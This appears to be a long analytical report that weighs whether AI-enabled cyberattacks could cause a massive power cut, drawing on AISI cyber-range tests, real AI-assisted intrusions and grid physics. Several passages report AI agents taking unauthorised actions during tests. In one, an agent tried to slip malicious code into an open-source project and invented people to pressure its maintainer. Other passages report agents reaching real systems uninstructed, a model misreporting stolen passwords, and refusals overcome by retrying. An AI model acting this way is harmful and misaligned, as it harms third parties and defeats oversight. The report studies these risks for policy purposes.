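The models' methods may matter more than their success rate. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

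AISI attached many caveats, and Zorz lists them:

- It had switched off the models' safeguards.
- Automatic protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One important Windows security feature was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked the latest updates.
- The network was small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the old equipment that accumulates in a real company.
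- A mistake in setting up a router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip an early stage of the attack.

Because of the router mistake, nobody knows whether the models would have got in from outside. The lack of defenders probably matters more for a real attack, because a median run of 15 hours gives an alert security team time to notice. Some of the other omissions could have made the test harder than a real attack, since old equipment and careless users often help attackers. AISI also thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved the results.

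The results support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical", the top level in its safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence mostly for the second ability.

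Tests on real products give more mixed results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, gave the model 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That is a big improvement in one generation, but GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the challenges.

### From a range to a real target

A real company may have people watching its network, but they may not be good at catching intruders. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent its own testers, posing as attackers, against two organisations that run critical infrastructure. The testers gained wide control at both. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the first intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). The testers were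 human, and two organisations are too few to generalise from. Still, an attacker who can try many targets only needs to find some that fail to detect the intrusion.

Detection also sets back a real attacker. In AISI's first ranges, a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm, and researchers could start again after each failure. At a real utility, one clumsy attempt can lead engineers to disconnect equipment, change every password and warn other companies.

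The biggest difference is that Zero Energy ends at the point where an attacker would have to start causing a power cut. To do damage by stopping a machine, an attacker has to know how the machine works. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) makes this argument from about forty attacks on industrial organisations that the security company Kaspersky reviewed for the second quarter of 2026. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The makers of another program, aimed at Israeli water plants, evidently wanted to do serious harm, but a coding error made the program delete itself, and they hadn't finished writing the part meant to operate the equipment.

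For about twenty years, this shortage of engineering knowledge has protected industrial sites from would-be attackers. AI could plausibly reduce the shortage, because a model trained on the manuals can explain unfamiliar equipment in seconds. But each power station has quirks that no manual records and that people learn only from experience, and an attacker can't easily practice on a copy of the station.

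### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

The first widely discussed case came in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including financial institutions. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The group succeeded against only a few targets, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* points out that a general-purpose model with ordinary security tools could do much of the work of a skilled team, without exotic malicious software.

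An attack in Mexico came closer to Hinton's scenario. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into nine Mexican government bodies, including the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, attributes most of the technical work in the intrusion to Claude. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for the attacker and kept revising it as parts failed. Dragos estimates that this cut the time needed to build the attacker's tools from days or weeks to hours.

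The attacker wanted data and showed no real knowledge of industrial systems. While mapping the office network, Claude identified a server that connected that network to the utility's operational technology and flagged the server as a valuable target. The attacker then had Claude try to guess the password. All the guesses failed, and Dragos found no sign that anyone got further.

Both sides of the argument about AI can use this case. Ordinary password discipline stopped the attack, and Dragos stresses that the AI contributed no new method of attacking industrial equipment. Dragos had also not seen AI agents disrupt infrastructure on their own in any real investigation. But the attacker got the idea of targeting the water system from the model, and might never have looked at it otherwise. The models in use that winter were also much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra.

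In October 2026 somebody attacked the European Commission with Artex, a free AI hacking program. It was the first cyberattack using an AI tool that the European Union had reported, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports more than ten days of disruption to staff systems such as payroll and medical reimbursements. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution. To cause the week-long financial outage Hinton forecasts, an attacker may not need to keep a system down for the whole week if its owners are too worried to turn it back on.

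The Commission's case was part of a wider increase in AI-assisted attacks. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in them since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Attackers were using familiar methods faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale.

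None of these attacks cut off electricity or stopped a country's payments. They do show that AI can do a substantial part of the work in a real intrusion, which is the first half of what Hinton's forecast requires. Attackers have used AI at least once to try to get from the office network to the machinery, but they couldn't get past a password.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in their own software before anyone else does. They have found so many that they are struggling to keep up with the repairs. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said on 3 November, the day Hinton's interview appeared, that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting such flaws.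 Horne nevertheless saw a "real prospect" of an unprecedented number of incidents in the coming months.

Clubic (November 2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4% as the total doubled, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400.

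Finding a flaw also doesn't improve security until somebody fixes it. Anthropic publishes a list of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. When VulnCheck reviewed the list, 217 flaws were marked as fixed and another 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). Some of those maintainers are volunteers. After they write a fix, every organisation that uses the software still has to install it, and a power company can't restart the computers that control a generator whenever it likes. Industrial equipment often stays in service for decades, sometimes long after its maker has stopped issuing updates.

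Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks AI currently favours attackers because defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If a grid operator's defensive agent crashes a control system, it causes the power cut it was meant to prevent, so the operator will want a person to approve each change. An attacker whose agent crashes a server loses only one attempt. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government research centre, adds that energy, water and finance companies have strong short-term reasons to stay connected. The connections save them money every month, but they can't measure resilience until they need it.

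After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). For a power company, taking a system off the internet is more realistic than installing fixes within hours, and it also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.

### Safeguards and open-weight models

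AISI tested the models without the safeguards that the public versions have. Companies train models to refuse requests for help with attacks, and run separate programs that watch for misuse. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. The model refused 91.5% of these requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

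The remaining 8.5% matters because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, eight attempts would give slightly better than even odds that at least one got through. But a long intrusion needs many requests, and the model may refuse any of them. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky and can close an account that keeps asking.

Companies can also give defenders a head start. In August, OpenAI delayed Astra because of its hacking ability and days later offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Defenders had complained that ordinary models kept refusing to help them.

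These protections work only when the company runs the model itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and nobody can monitor that use or withdraw the model later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. One of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but AISI got round this by asking again. A long run on a cyber range cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's model and roughly $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

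GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, anyone could download a model of similar hacking skill some time between March and June 2027, at least half a year before the period Hinton named ends. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) puts the lag at the slower end of that range. The lag would have to double to 14 months to delay such a model until after 2027. That is possible. AISI warns that its results don't show whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that closed models made from April onwards.

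Attackers who use weaker models may also be less far behind than the lag between models suggests. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and keeps track of its work, then closed the gap. Artex plays much the same role for attackers and is already free.

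### Who would want an outage

An attacker who can cause an outage still needs a reason to do it. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI will very probably make hostile actors faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals much. Their existing goals are therefore the best guide to what they will do with AI.

**States** have the most skill and patience. A state could use a large power cut to punish an enemy, distract it during a crisis or turn its public against a war. In 2024 American agencies said that the Chinese state hackers called Volt Typhoon had hidden inside the networks of US energy and water companies, in some cases for at least five years, without disrupting them. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing for a possible conflict. If China used that access in peacetime, it would lose the access and invite retaliation, perhaps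 by military force. It would also lose a great deal if payments stopped working for a week in the countries that buy its exports.

A government already in open conflict has less to lose. Russia has cut off electricity in Ukraine by hacking, and Help Net Security reports that investigators traced the attack on the Israeli food producer to an Iranian state group. CISA and other American agencies have also tracked a group, which they believe is linked to Iran, inside industrial controllers at US water and energy sites since at least March 2026. The intruders altered the readings on some operators' screens, and nobody has reported that they needed AI. The intrusions suggest that at least one state's hackers are willing to interfere with American utilities, though they have caused nothing close to a massive brownout.

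The threat of retaliation deters an attacker only if the victim can work out who attacked. Investigators often identify a group partly by its tools and habits. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use Artex, so investigators who find it on a network learn little about who broke in. If agents also write fresh code for each target, as Claude did in Monterrey, investigators will have even fewer clues. A cautious government might then think it could get away with an attack it would otherwise never have risked.

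The NCSC warned in November 2026 that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026). That is almost a year longer than Hinton allowed, and such attacks can fail.

**Criminals** want money, and most of them would rather avoid causing a national emergency, because a ransom is little use to a gang being hunted by police and intelligence agencies across the country. In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the eastern United States. The company shut its pipeline for several days as a precaution. DarkSide said it wanted to make money, not cause "problems for society", and soon announced that it was closing down. American officials recovered most of the bitcoin the company had paid in ransom.

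A week-long financial outage would be worse for thieves, who need working banks and exchanges to turn stolen money into something they can spend. North Korea, which the FBI blames for the October theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, has the same problem. The Colonial case shows how criminals could still cause an outage they don't want.

A small group with a political or religious cause might want the highly visible disruption that a criminal gang avoids. Such groups have had plenty of motive but very little skill, so AI could make a larger difference to them than to China or Russia. The Monterrey attacker knew little about industrial systems and still got as far as the login for one. Such an attacker would need a more capable model or a weaker password to get in, and probably more than that to cause a large outage.

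**Agents acting without instruction** have no grievance and nothing to gain from a blackout itself. As with the Hugging Face break-in, the harm would be a side effect of pursuing another goal, or of damaging a system the agent was only passing through. Threats of prison or retaliation do not deter these agents, so prevention depends on the people who run them.

Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all unexpectedly reached real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. Noqta reports that in AISI's own tests, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to put pressure on the volunteer who maintained it. AISI found no evidence of harm and isolated the machines within an hour. Willison, a software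 developer, was not surprised by the incident, since AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the programs that block hacking.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, thinks the circumstances were "extremely bespoke to testing" and very unlikely to recur in the real world. He is right about ordinary businesses, which don't remove an agent's safeguards and order it to hack, but criminals do. Someone who runs a downloaded model inside a program like Artex has recreated the main conditions of the test, with no AISI employee ready to stop the agent. The agent most likely to attack a power company without being told to may therefore be one that a criminal sent to attack someone else.

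## Whether a cyberattack could cause a large power cut

Engineers design power grids to survive sudden failures, so an attacker who controls a power company's computers won't necessarily black out many customers. Lightning hits lines and turbines break down all the time without most customers noticing. To cause a large power cut, a cyberattack would have to cut off more power, more quickly, than the accidents operators already prepare for.

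### How a grid stays up

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at every moment. In a conventional power station, a turbine spins a heavy generator. All such generators on a grid turn in step, and their speed sets how often the current alternates, which is 50 times a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. When customers use more than the power stations produce, the missing energy comes out of the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency falls. It rises when customers use less, so operators can tell from the frequency whether production matches use.

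Heavy machines don't slow down instantly. Engineers call this inertia, and a simple formula gives the speed at which the frequency starts to fall:

rate of fall = (normal frequency × power lost) ÷ (2 × energy stored in the spinning machines)

Halving the stored energy makes the frequency fall twice as fast. Wind and solar farms mostly connect through electronics and add little inertia, so the operator of a grid that relies on them has less time to react.

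Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by Britain's energy regulator, explains what happens next. Reserves such as batteries and power stations running below full output automatically add power within seconds. The control room then calls on slower reserves. If the frequency keeps falling, automatic switches cut off customers in some districts until demand matches the remaining supply, as a last resort to prevent a nationwide power cut.

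Failures spread because equipment disconnects automatically to avoid damage. A generator disconnects when the frequency or voltage leaves its safe range. The grid then loses that generator's output, which moves the frequency further and may cause another generator to disconnect. Similarly, when an overloaded power line switches off, its power flows onto neighbouring lines and may overload those too. In August 2003 a failure of this kind began in Ohio and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A software fault had silenced the alarms in the local utility's control room, so the staff didn't realise how serious the problem was.

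### Britain, 9 August 2019

At 4.52 on a Friday afternoon, lightning struck a high-voltage line north of London. Mainland Britain had 12,370 lightning strikes that day, and no other seriously affected the grid. Protective equipment dealt with this one in under a tenth of a second, but two large power producers failed almost simultaneously and independently of each other. At Hornsea, an offshore wind farm, the turbines' controls reacted wrongly to the disturbance. At Little Barford, a gas-fired power station, a steam turbine shut down because its speed sensors gave conflicting readings.

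The sequence below comes from the *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by the Electricity System Operator (ESO), which ran the grid. Power figures are in megawatts (MW).

| Time after the strike | What happened | Generation lost so far | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 second | Hornsea drops 737 MW, Little Barford's steam turbine 244 MW, small local generators 150 MW | 1,131 MW | Falling fast |
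| Moments later | The rapid fall makes more small generators disconnect (350 MW) | 1,481 MW | Falling fast |
| 25 seconds | Reserves halt the fall | 1,481 MW | 49.1 Hz |
| 58 seconds | A gas turbine at Little Barford shuts down (210 MW) | 1,691 MW | Falling again from 49.2 Hz |
| 76 seconds | Local networks automatically cut off customers | 1,691 MW | 48.8 Hz |
| 85 seconds | A second gas turbine shuts down (187 MW) | 1,878 MW | Recovering |
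| 5 minutes | The control room has brought in more power | 1,878 MW | 50 Hz |
| 45 minutes | The last customers are back | | 50 Hz |

The ESO was holding enough reserve to cover the loss of the largest single source on the grid, which was 1,000 MW, but the grid lost nearly twice that. About 1.1 million customers had no power for between 15 and 45 minutes. Ofgem later put the number of customers at 1.15 million and the loss before they were disconnected at 1,990 MW or more. The estimates differ partly because nobody was measuring the small generators' output in real time.

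Older small generators disconnect when the frequency falls faster than 0.125 Hz a second, and the initial loss of 1,131 MW was enough to make it fall that fast. The formula therefore implies that the spinning machines held less than about 226 gigajoules, which is under eight seconds of the country's consumption that afternoon.

An attacker would want to make several large sources fail within a second, as happened here by bad luck. Losing about 6% of the country's supply cut off only about 4% of demand, for less than an hour, because the last-resort measure worked. This was strictly a brownout, since the grid kept running, but it wasn't a "massive" one, so an attack with the same effect would not fulfil Hinton's forecast.

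The effects outside the power industry lasted longer. Dozens of trains shut down automatically when the frequency dropped, and about 30 of them couldn't restart until a technician arrived. Train companies cancelled 371 services and cut short another 220. Some water pumps also failed to switch to backup power.

### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) calls the attack the first documented one on critical operational technology to cause a large-scale blackout. The companies restored power within about six hours, largely by sending staff to the substations to work the switches by hand. They ran parts of their networks manually for months afterwards.

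A second attack, on 17 December 2016, hit one transmission substation near Kyiv. It cut about a fifth of the city's electricity consumption for a little over an hour. There is no reliable count of the customers affected. The hackers had better software than the year before and a more important target, but the power cut was much shorter. Dragos later concluded that they had also tried and failed to set up physical damage to equipment.

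A capable group with close ties to Russian military intelligence carried out both attacks on a country Russia was already fighting, but neither came close to causing a national power cut.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyberattack response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only aim was destruction. The attackers permanently damaged some equipment, and grid operators lost contact with the farms. But the farms kept generating electricity, and security software at the heating plant blocked the attackers' destructive program. No customers lost electricity.

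CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed another attack from the same month, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. This time the attackers stopped a steam turbine. The plant's staff reacted quickly, the interruption was short, and the heating stayed on. Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers got in. They found that a common configuration mistake had helped, and they believe the same mistake exists in many other countries.

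Reports differ on how close Poland came to a power cut. Polish officials said that up to half a million people could have lost electricity, according to The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland’s power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says*. That is close to the number of customers who get *heat* from the large plant, so somebody may have confused the two. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* says that losing all 30 farms at once wouldn't have affected the stability of the Polish grid at that time.

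ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* puts the capacity of the affected sites at about 1,200 MW, or roughly 5% of Poland's output. Poland shares its frequency with most of continental Europe, where operators together hold reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. The attackers would have needed more than twice as much capacity just to use up those reserves. Britain, which has to keep its own frequency steady, had to cut people off when it lost a similar share of its output in 2019.

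Dragos, which helped one of the victims, was more worried. Its report *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* describes the first major coordinated attack on many small generating sites, and warns that attackers with the same access could cause power cuts if they learned more about each site or reached more sites. Dragos attributes the attack, with moderate confidence, to the group behind the Ukrainian power cuts. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure largely matched that of a different group, which Western governments also link to Russia.

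A cyberattack may have caused a more recent power cut in Israel. On 27 November 2026, Industrial Cyber Brief's *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026) relayed a Times of India report of an attack on the country's grid, but warned that the cause was unconfirmed. Early reports often blame hackers for power cuts that turn out to have ordinary causes, so this incident can't yet be counted as a confirmed case.

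### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal, where about 55 million people live, lost all their power just after 12:30 pm on 28 April 2025. This is the best recent example of a national power failure, and hackers did not cause it. According to Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of supply and Portugal lost 5,900 MW in a collapse that took about 90 seconds.

This time the problem was voltage, the electrical pressure that pushes current through the network. It has to stay within a range, and that day it rose too high. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, found that many interacting factors led to fast voltage increases and generators disconnecting one after another. Cutting off customers, which saved Britain's grid in 2019, doesn't fix high voltage and can make it worse, because voltage tends to rise on lightly loaded lines.

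Restarting a dead grid is slow because most power stations need electricity to start. Engineers begin with a few that can start alone, usually hydroelectric ones, build small separate networks around them, and then join the networks. Neighbouring countries can also send power, as France and Morocco did. Power Peak Digest reports that some early restart attempts failed and that certain lines kept disconnecting. Portugal's transmission network was fully back at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at 04:00, about 12 and 16 hours after the collapse.

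If hackers using AI had caused this power cut, it would clearly fulfil the power-cut part of Hinton's forecast. It also fits his remark about recovery, since both countries were nearly back to normal within a day or two.

The blackout lends some support to fears of an attack. It took 90 seconds, nobody had to destroy anything, and it was the first in Europe caused by excess voltage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). Operators had not prepared properly for a failure they had never seen, and there may be others like it. But Maturana and Blackburn (2026) quote the experts' description of a "perfect storm of multiple factors". An attacker would have to create such conditions, or recognise them and strike during the right few minutes. The blackout was also Europe's most severe in more than 20 years, so grids rarely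 fall into this state.

### How large an attack would have to be

The most famous scenario of a successful attack is *Business Blackout* (2015), which the insurance market Lloyd's published with researchers at the University of Cambridge. In the scenario, as described in slides from Cambridge Judge Business School (2015), malicious software gets into the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States. It stays hidden until a chosen day, when it takes control of 50 generators and makes them burn out. The failure spreads, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC lose power.

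Canadian Underwriter's *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid reveals potentially catastrophic impact* (2015) reports that such an attack would cost the American economy $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the most extreme version of the scenario. Insurers would pay between $21.4 billion and $71.1 billion. Lloyd's announcement, *New Lloyd’s study highlights wide ranging implications of cyber attacks* (2015), also predicts that ports would close, water supplies would be interrupted, and more people would die as health and safety systems failed.

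The scenario removes more than 17 terawatt-hours of electricity. Divided among 93 million people, that is about 183 kilowatt-hours each, or five to six days of electricity at the average American rate of use. Some places would get power back much sooner and others much later.

This scenario differs from Spain's blackout because the attack damages generators. Spanish engineers could restart their power stations because the equipment still worked, while a burnt-out generator may take months to replace. *Business Blackout* had some basis for assuming such damage, since American government researchers wrecked a diesel generator through its controls in a 2007 test. But the researchers had one machine to themselves, while the attackers in the scenario have to wreck 50 machines at different companies without anyone noticing beforehand. *Business Blackout* assumes they succeed because it was designed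 as a stress test for insurers, who need to know what an extreme loss would look like. Lloyd's also earns money from insurance against cyberattacks, so it had a commercial reason to choose a dramatic case.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that a cyberattack would have to cut off power to around 100 million people for about a week to cause $100 billion in damage. It says this is about ten thousand times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused. A rough calculation supports that ratio. A hundred million people without power for a week comes to 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times more than the 1.35 million customer-hours lost when 225,000 Ukrainian customers were cut off for six hours. The Iberian blackout came to around 800 million person-hours, which is hundreds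 of times more than the Ukrainian outage but only about a twentieth of the outage in GovAI's estimate.

Hinton's forecast could come true with far less than $100 billion of damage. GovAI thinks attacks causing $10 billion look much easier, and that figure is closer to what the forecast requires. According to Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack*, Dragos and the consultancy Brattle Group estimated that an attack cutting off 100,000 customers would cost nearly $39 million a day. At that rate, $10 billion corresponds to about 26 million customers losing power for a day, or 3.7 million for a week, either of which would count as "massive".

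Researchers who model more restrained attackers estimate smaller power cuts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a highly skilled state group that wants to be able to knock out a large part of the American grid in a crisis without making retaliation certain. The modelled attack cuts off about a million customers, which is more than four times the Ukrainian total but less than 1% of American customers. It would be major news, but people could disagree about whether it was a "massive brownout".

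### The case that AI changes the odds

If AI made hackers only a little better at breaking into power companies, a national power cut wouldn't become much more likely. GovAI found that attackers are held back by the need to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets, rather than by any single technical obstacle. Even the best state hacking groups have a limited number of skilled people, and each target would occupy some of them for weeks or months.

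AI agents might well relieve the labour shortage that GovAI identifies, because an attacker can run as many copies as it can pay for. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 divided up work and shared what they learned without anyone telling them to. But they were attacking ordinary computers, and nobody has shown agents doing the same across fifty power stations.

Speed would also help an attacker stay hidden. At the large Polish heating plant, investigators found signs of an intruder from March 2025, nine months before the attack, although they couldn't confirm that it was the same one. The longer an intruder spends inside a network, the more likely somebody is to notice. If defenders had a 2% chance each month of discovering any one intrusion, an attacker who needed 50 sites and took three months to prepare would have only about a 5% chance of staying hidden at all of them.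 If AI shortened the preparation to a week, the chance would be nearly 80%. A fast attacker would probably be more conspicuous, which would lower that figure, but even one who was much easier to notice would have a better chance of staying hidden than one who took three months.

AI could also spread expertise to groups that lack it, as the attack on the Monterrey water utility began to suggest. There are signs of more attempts. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* described an active threat to American energy, water and agricultural companies. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) described a wave of attacks that raised doubts about how prepared utilities were. Two months later *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported research showing that models were improving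 at this kind of hacking.

### The case that it changes little

Specialists in industrial security tend to be calmer than AI researchers about all this, for three main reasons.

Two power stations of the same age may have different controllers, wiring and safety limits, so an attack that works at one may do nothing at the other. Protective devices also respond to physical conditions, and many act locally within a fraction of a second. They will disconnect a generator that is spinning too fast whether a hacker or a broken valve caused it. Finally, people can take over. Ukrainian engineers restored the supply by hand in 2015, and staff at the smaller Polish plant limited the damage in 2025.

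Each of these defences has a weakness. Equipment that disconnects to protect itself also stops supplying power, and in Spain this helped the failure spread. Manual operation requires enough trained staff close to the substations, and companies that have automated their networks may now have fewer of them. Ukraine's older, less automated grid was probably easier to run by hand than a modern one would be.

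Variety is also declining. Dragos says small wind and solar sites often share a standard design, so an attack that works at one can work at many. Their owners have tight budgets and need remote access for maintenance, and many sites are too small for the rules that apply to large power stations. The attackers in the Polish case exploited weaknesses that recurred from site to site.

On the other hand, an attacker has to hit far more of these sites to have an effect, which suggests that a grid with many small parts is safer. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* takes the opposite view. It counts more than 7,300 power plants and 600,000 miles of high-voltage lines in the United States, and treats the grid's scale, age and fragmentation as weaknesses. Both views can be right, because a large, fragmented grid gives an intruder many ways in but makes each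 one less valuable. AI helps the intruder because breaking into many sites takes less effort with it.

The attack in Poland is the best evidence that breaching many sites isn't enough to cause a large power cut. The attackers reached more than 30 sites on the same day, including the industrial equipment, but the power stayed on. They would have needed control of several thousand megawatts, a much better understanding of the grid, or a time when the grid was already under strain.

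AI therefore seems likely to make local and regional power cuts noticeably more common, because those depend mostly on breaking into one company's systems and knowing its equipment. A national power cut remains much harder to cause. It requires either simultaneous success at many large sites or an unstable grid, and AI skill at hacking helps with only part of the first. Physical destruction on the scale described in *Business Blackout* would be harder still, but Hinton's forecast requires only a national power cut lasting some hours.

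### What regulators and security firms say

Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting US undersecretary of energy, said in March 2026 that there was "a growing surface of attack" as the grid expanded to supply AI. McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, adds that the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach. In June, the acting head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, called major disruptions to critical infrastructure inevitable. According to Geller (2026), in *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*, the government has shifted its strategy from preventing attacks towards recovering from them. Critical infrastructure also includes pipelines, hospitals and water, so the prediction could come true without a large power cut.

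In September 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity transmission, proposed to approve stricter security rules for smaller sites because attackers could strike a number of them together, and the small attacks could add up to a large one. Three months earlier it had approved a requirement for the more important sites to watch for intruders inside their networks, as well as at the edges. Utilities usually get years to comply with such rules, so much of the benefit will come after 2027.

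Dragos has published some of the most alarming assessments. Its *Electric Grid Cybersecurity* says that in 2025 the threat went beyond gaining access and included "deliberate, active preparation for operational impact". In a press release, Dragos said that a group it calls KAMACITE spent 2025 systematically mapping industrial control systems across American infrastructure. Dragos sells software that detects intruders in such systems, so it benefits when utilities are frightened.

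Dragos complained that public discussion had in some cases amplified "fear and hype" about AI attacking infrastructure by itself. Dragos sells monitoring and could profit from that fear, which makes its scepticism more persuasive. Still, it went on to recommend more monitoring, and AI models have improved since.

Waterfall Security Solutions, another vendor, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. That is a modest number from a company that sells protection against such attacks. The count covers every industry, and most of the attacks did not involve a national grid.

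### When AI data centres disturb the grid

AI could also contribute to a large power cut without an attack, because it uses so much electricity. On 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Automatic switches tried several times to restore the line, and the voltage dipped briefly each time. About 60 data centres moved to their own backup power in response, and the grid lost 1,500 MW of demand within about a minute and a half.

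Unlike in the British accident, supply suddenly exceeded demand, so the frequency and voltage rose. The frequency rose only slightly because Virginia belongs to a grid that covers most of eastern North America, and operators brought the voltage back down. No homes lost power. But 1,500 MW is 50% more than the loss Britain was prepared for in 2019, and rising voltage caused Spain's blackout. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the grid's reliability standards, reviewed the incident in January 2025 and warned that operators weren't used to losing so much demand at once. The data centres also reconnected slowly, because staff had to reconnect many of them by hand.

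AI data centres are growing quickly, and a single large site can now use as much power as a city. If several of them disconnected from a smaller grid at once in 2027, the voltage could soar and black out a country. Newspapers would say that AI had caused the blackout, which would be true in a sense, but it wouldn't be the event Hinton described, because nobody would have attacked the grid and the AI would only have consumed electricity. Aluminium smelters that disconnected together could cause the same blackout.

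A deliberate version is harder to classify. *Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a warning that hackers could threaten grids by hijacking cloud accounts, since training AI models can cause spikes in electricity use. That would be a cyberattack carried out through AI data centres, but it would be AI-enabled in the sense used here only if an AI system did a substantial part of the work, for example if an AI agent took over the accounts.

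Politicians might not care about the distinction. A country that lost power because of AI data centres would probably demand rules for AI companies. But those rules would most likely be about electricity, such as how data centres must behave when the voltage dips, and would do nothing about the dangers that worry Hinton.

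## Whether the financial system could be down for a week

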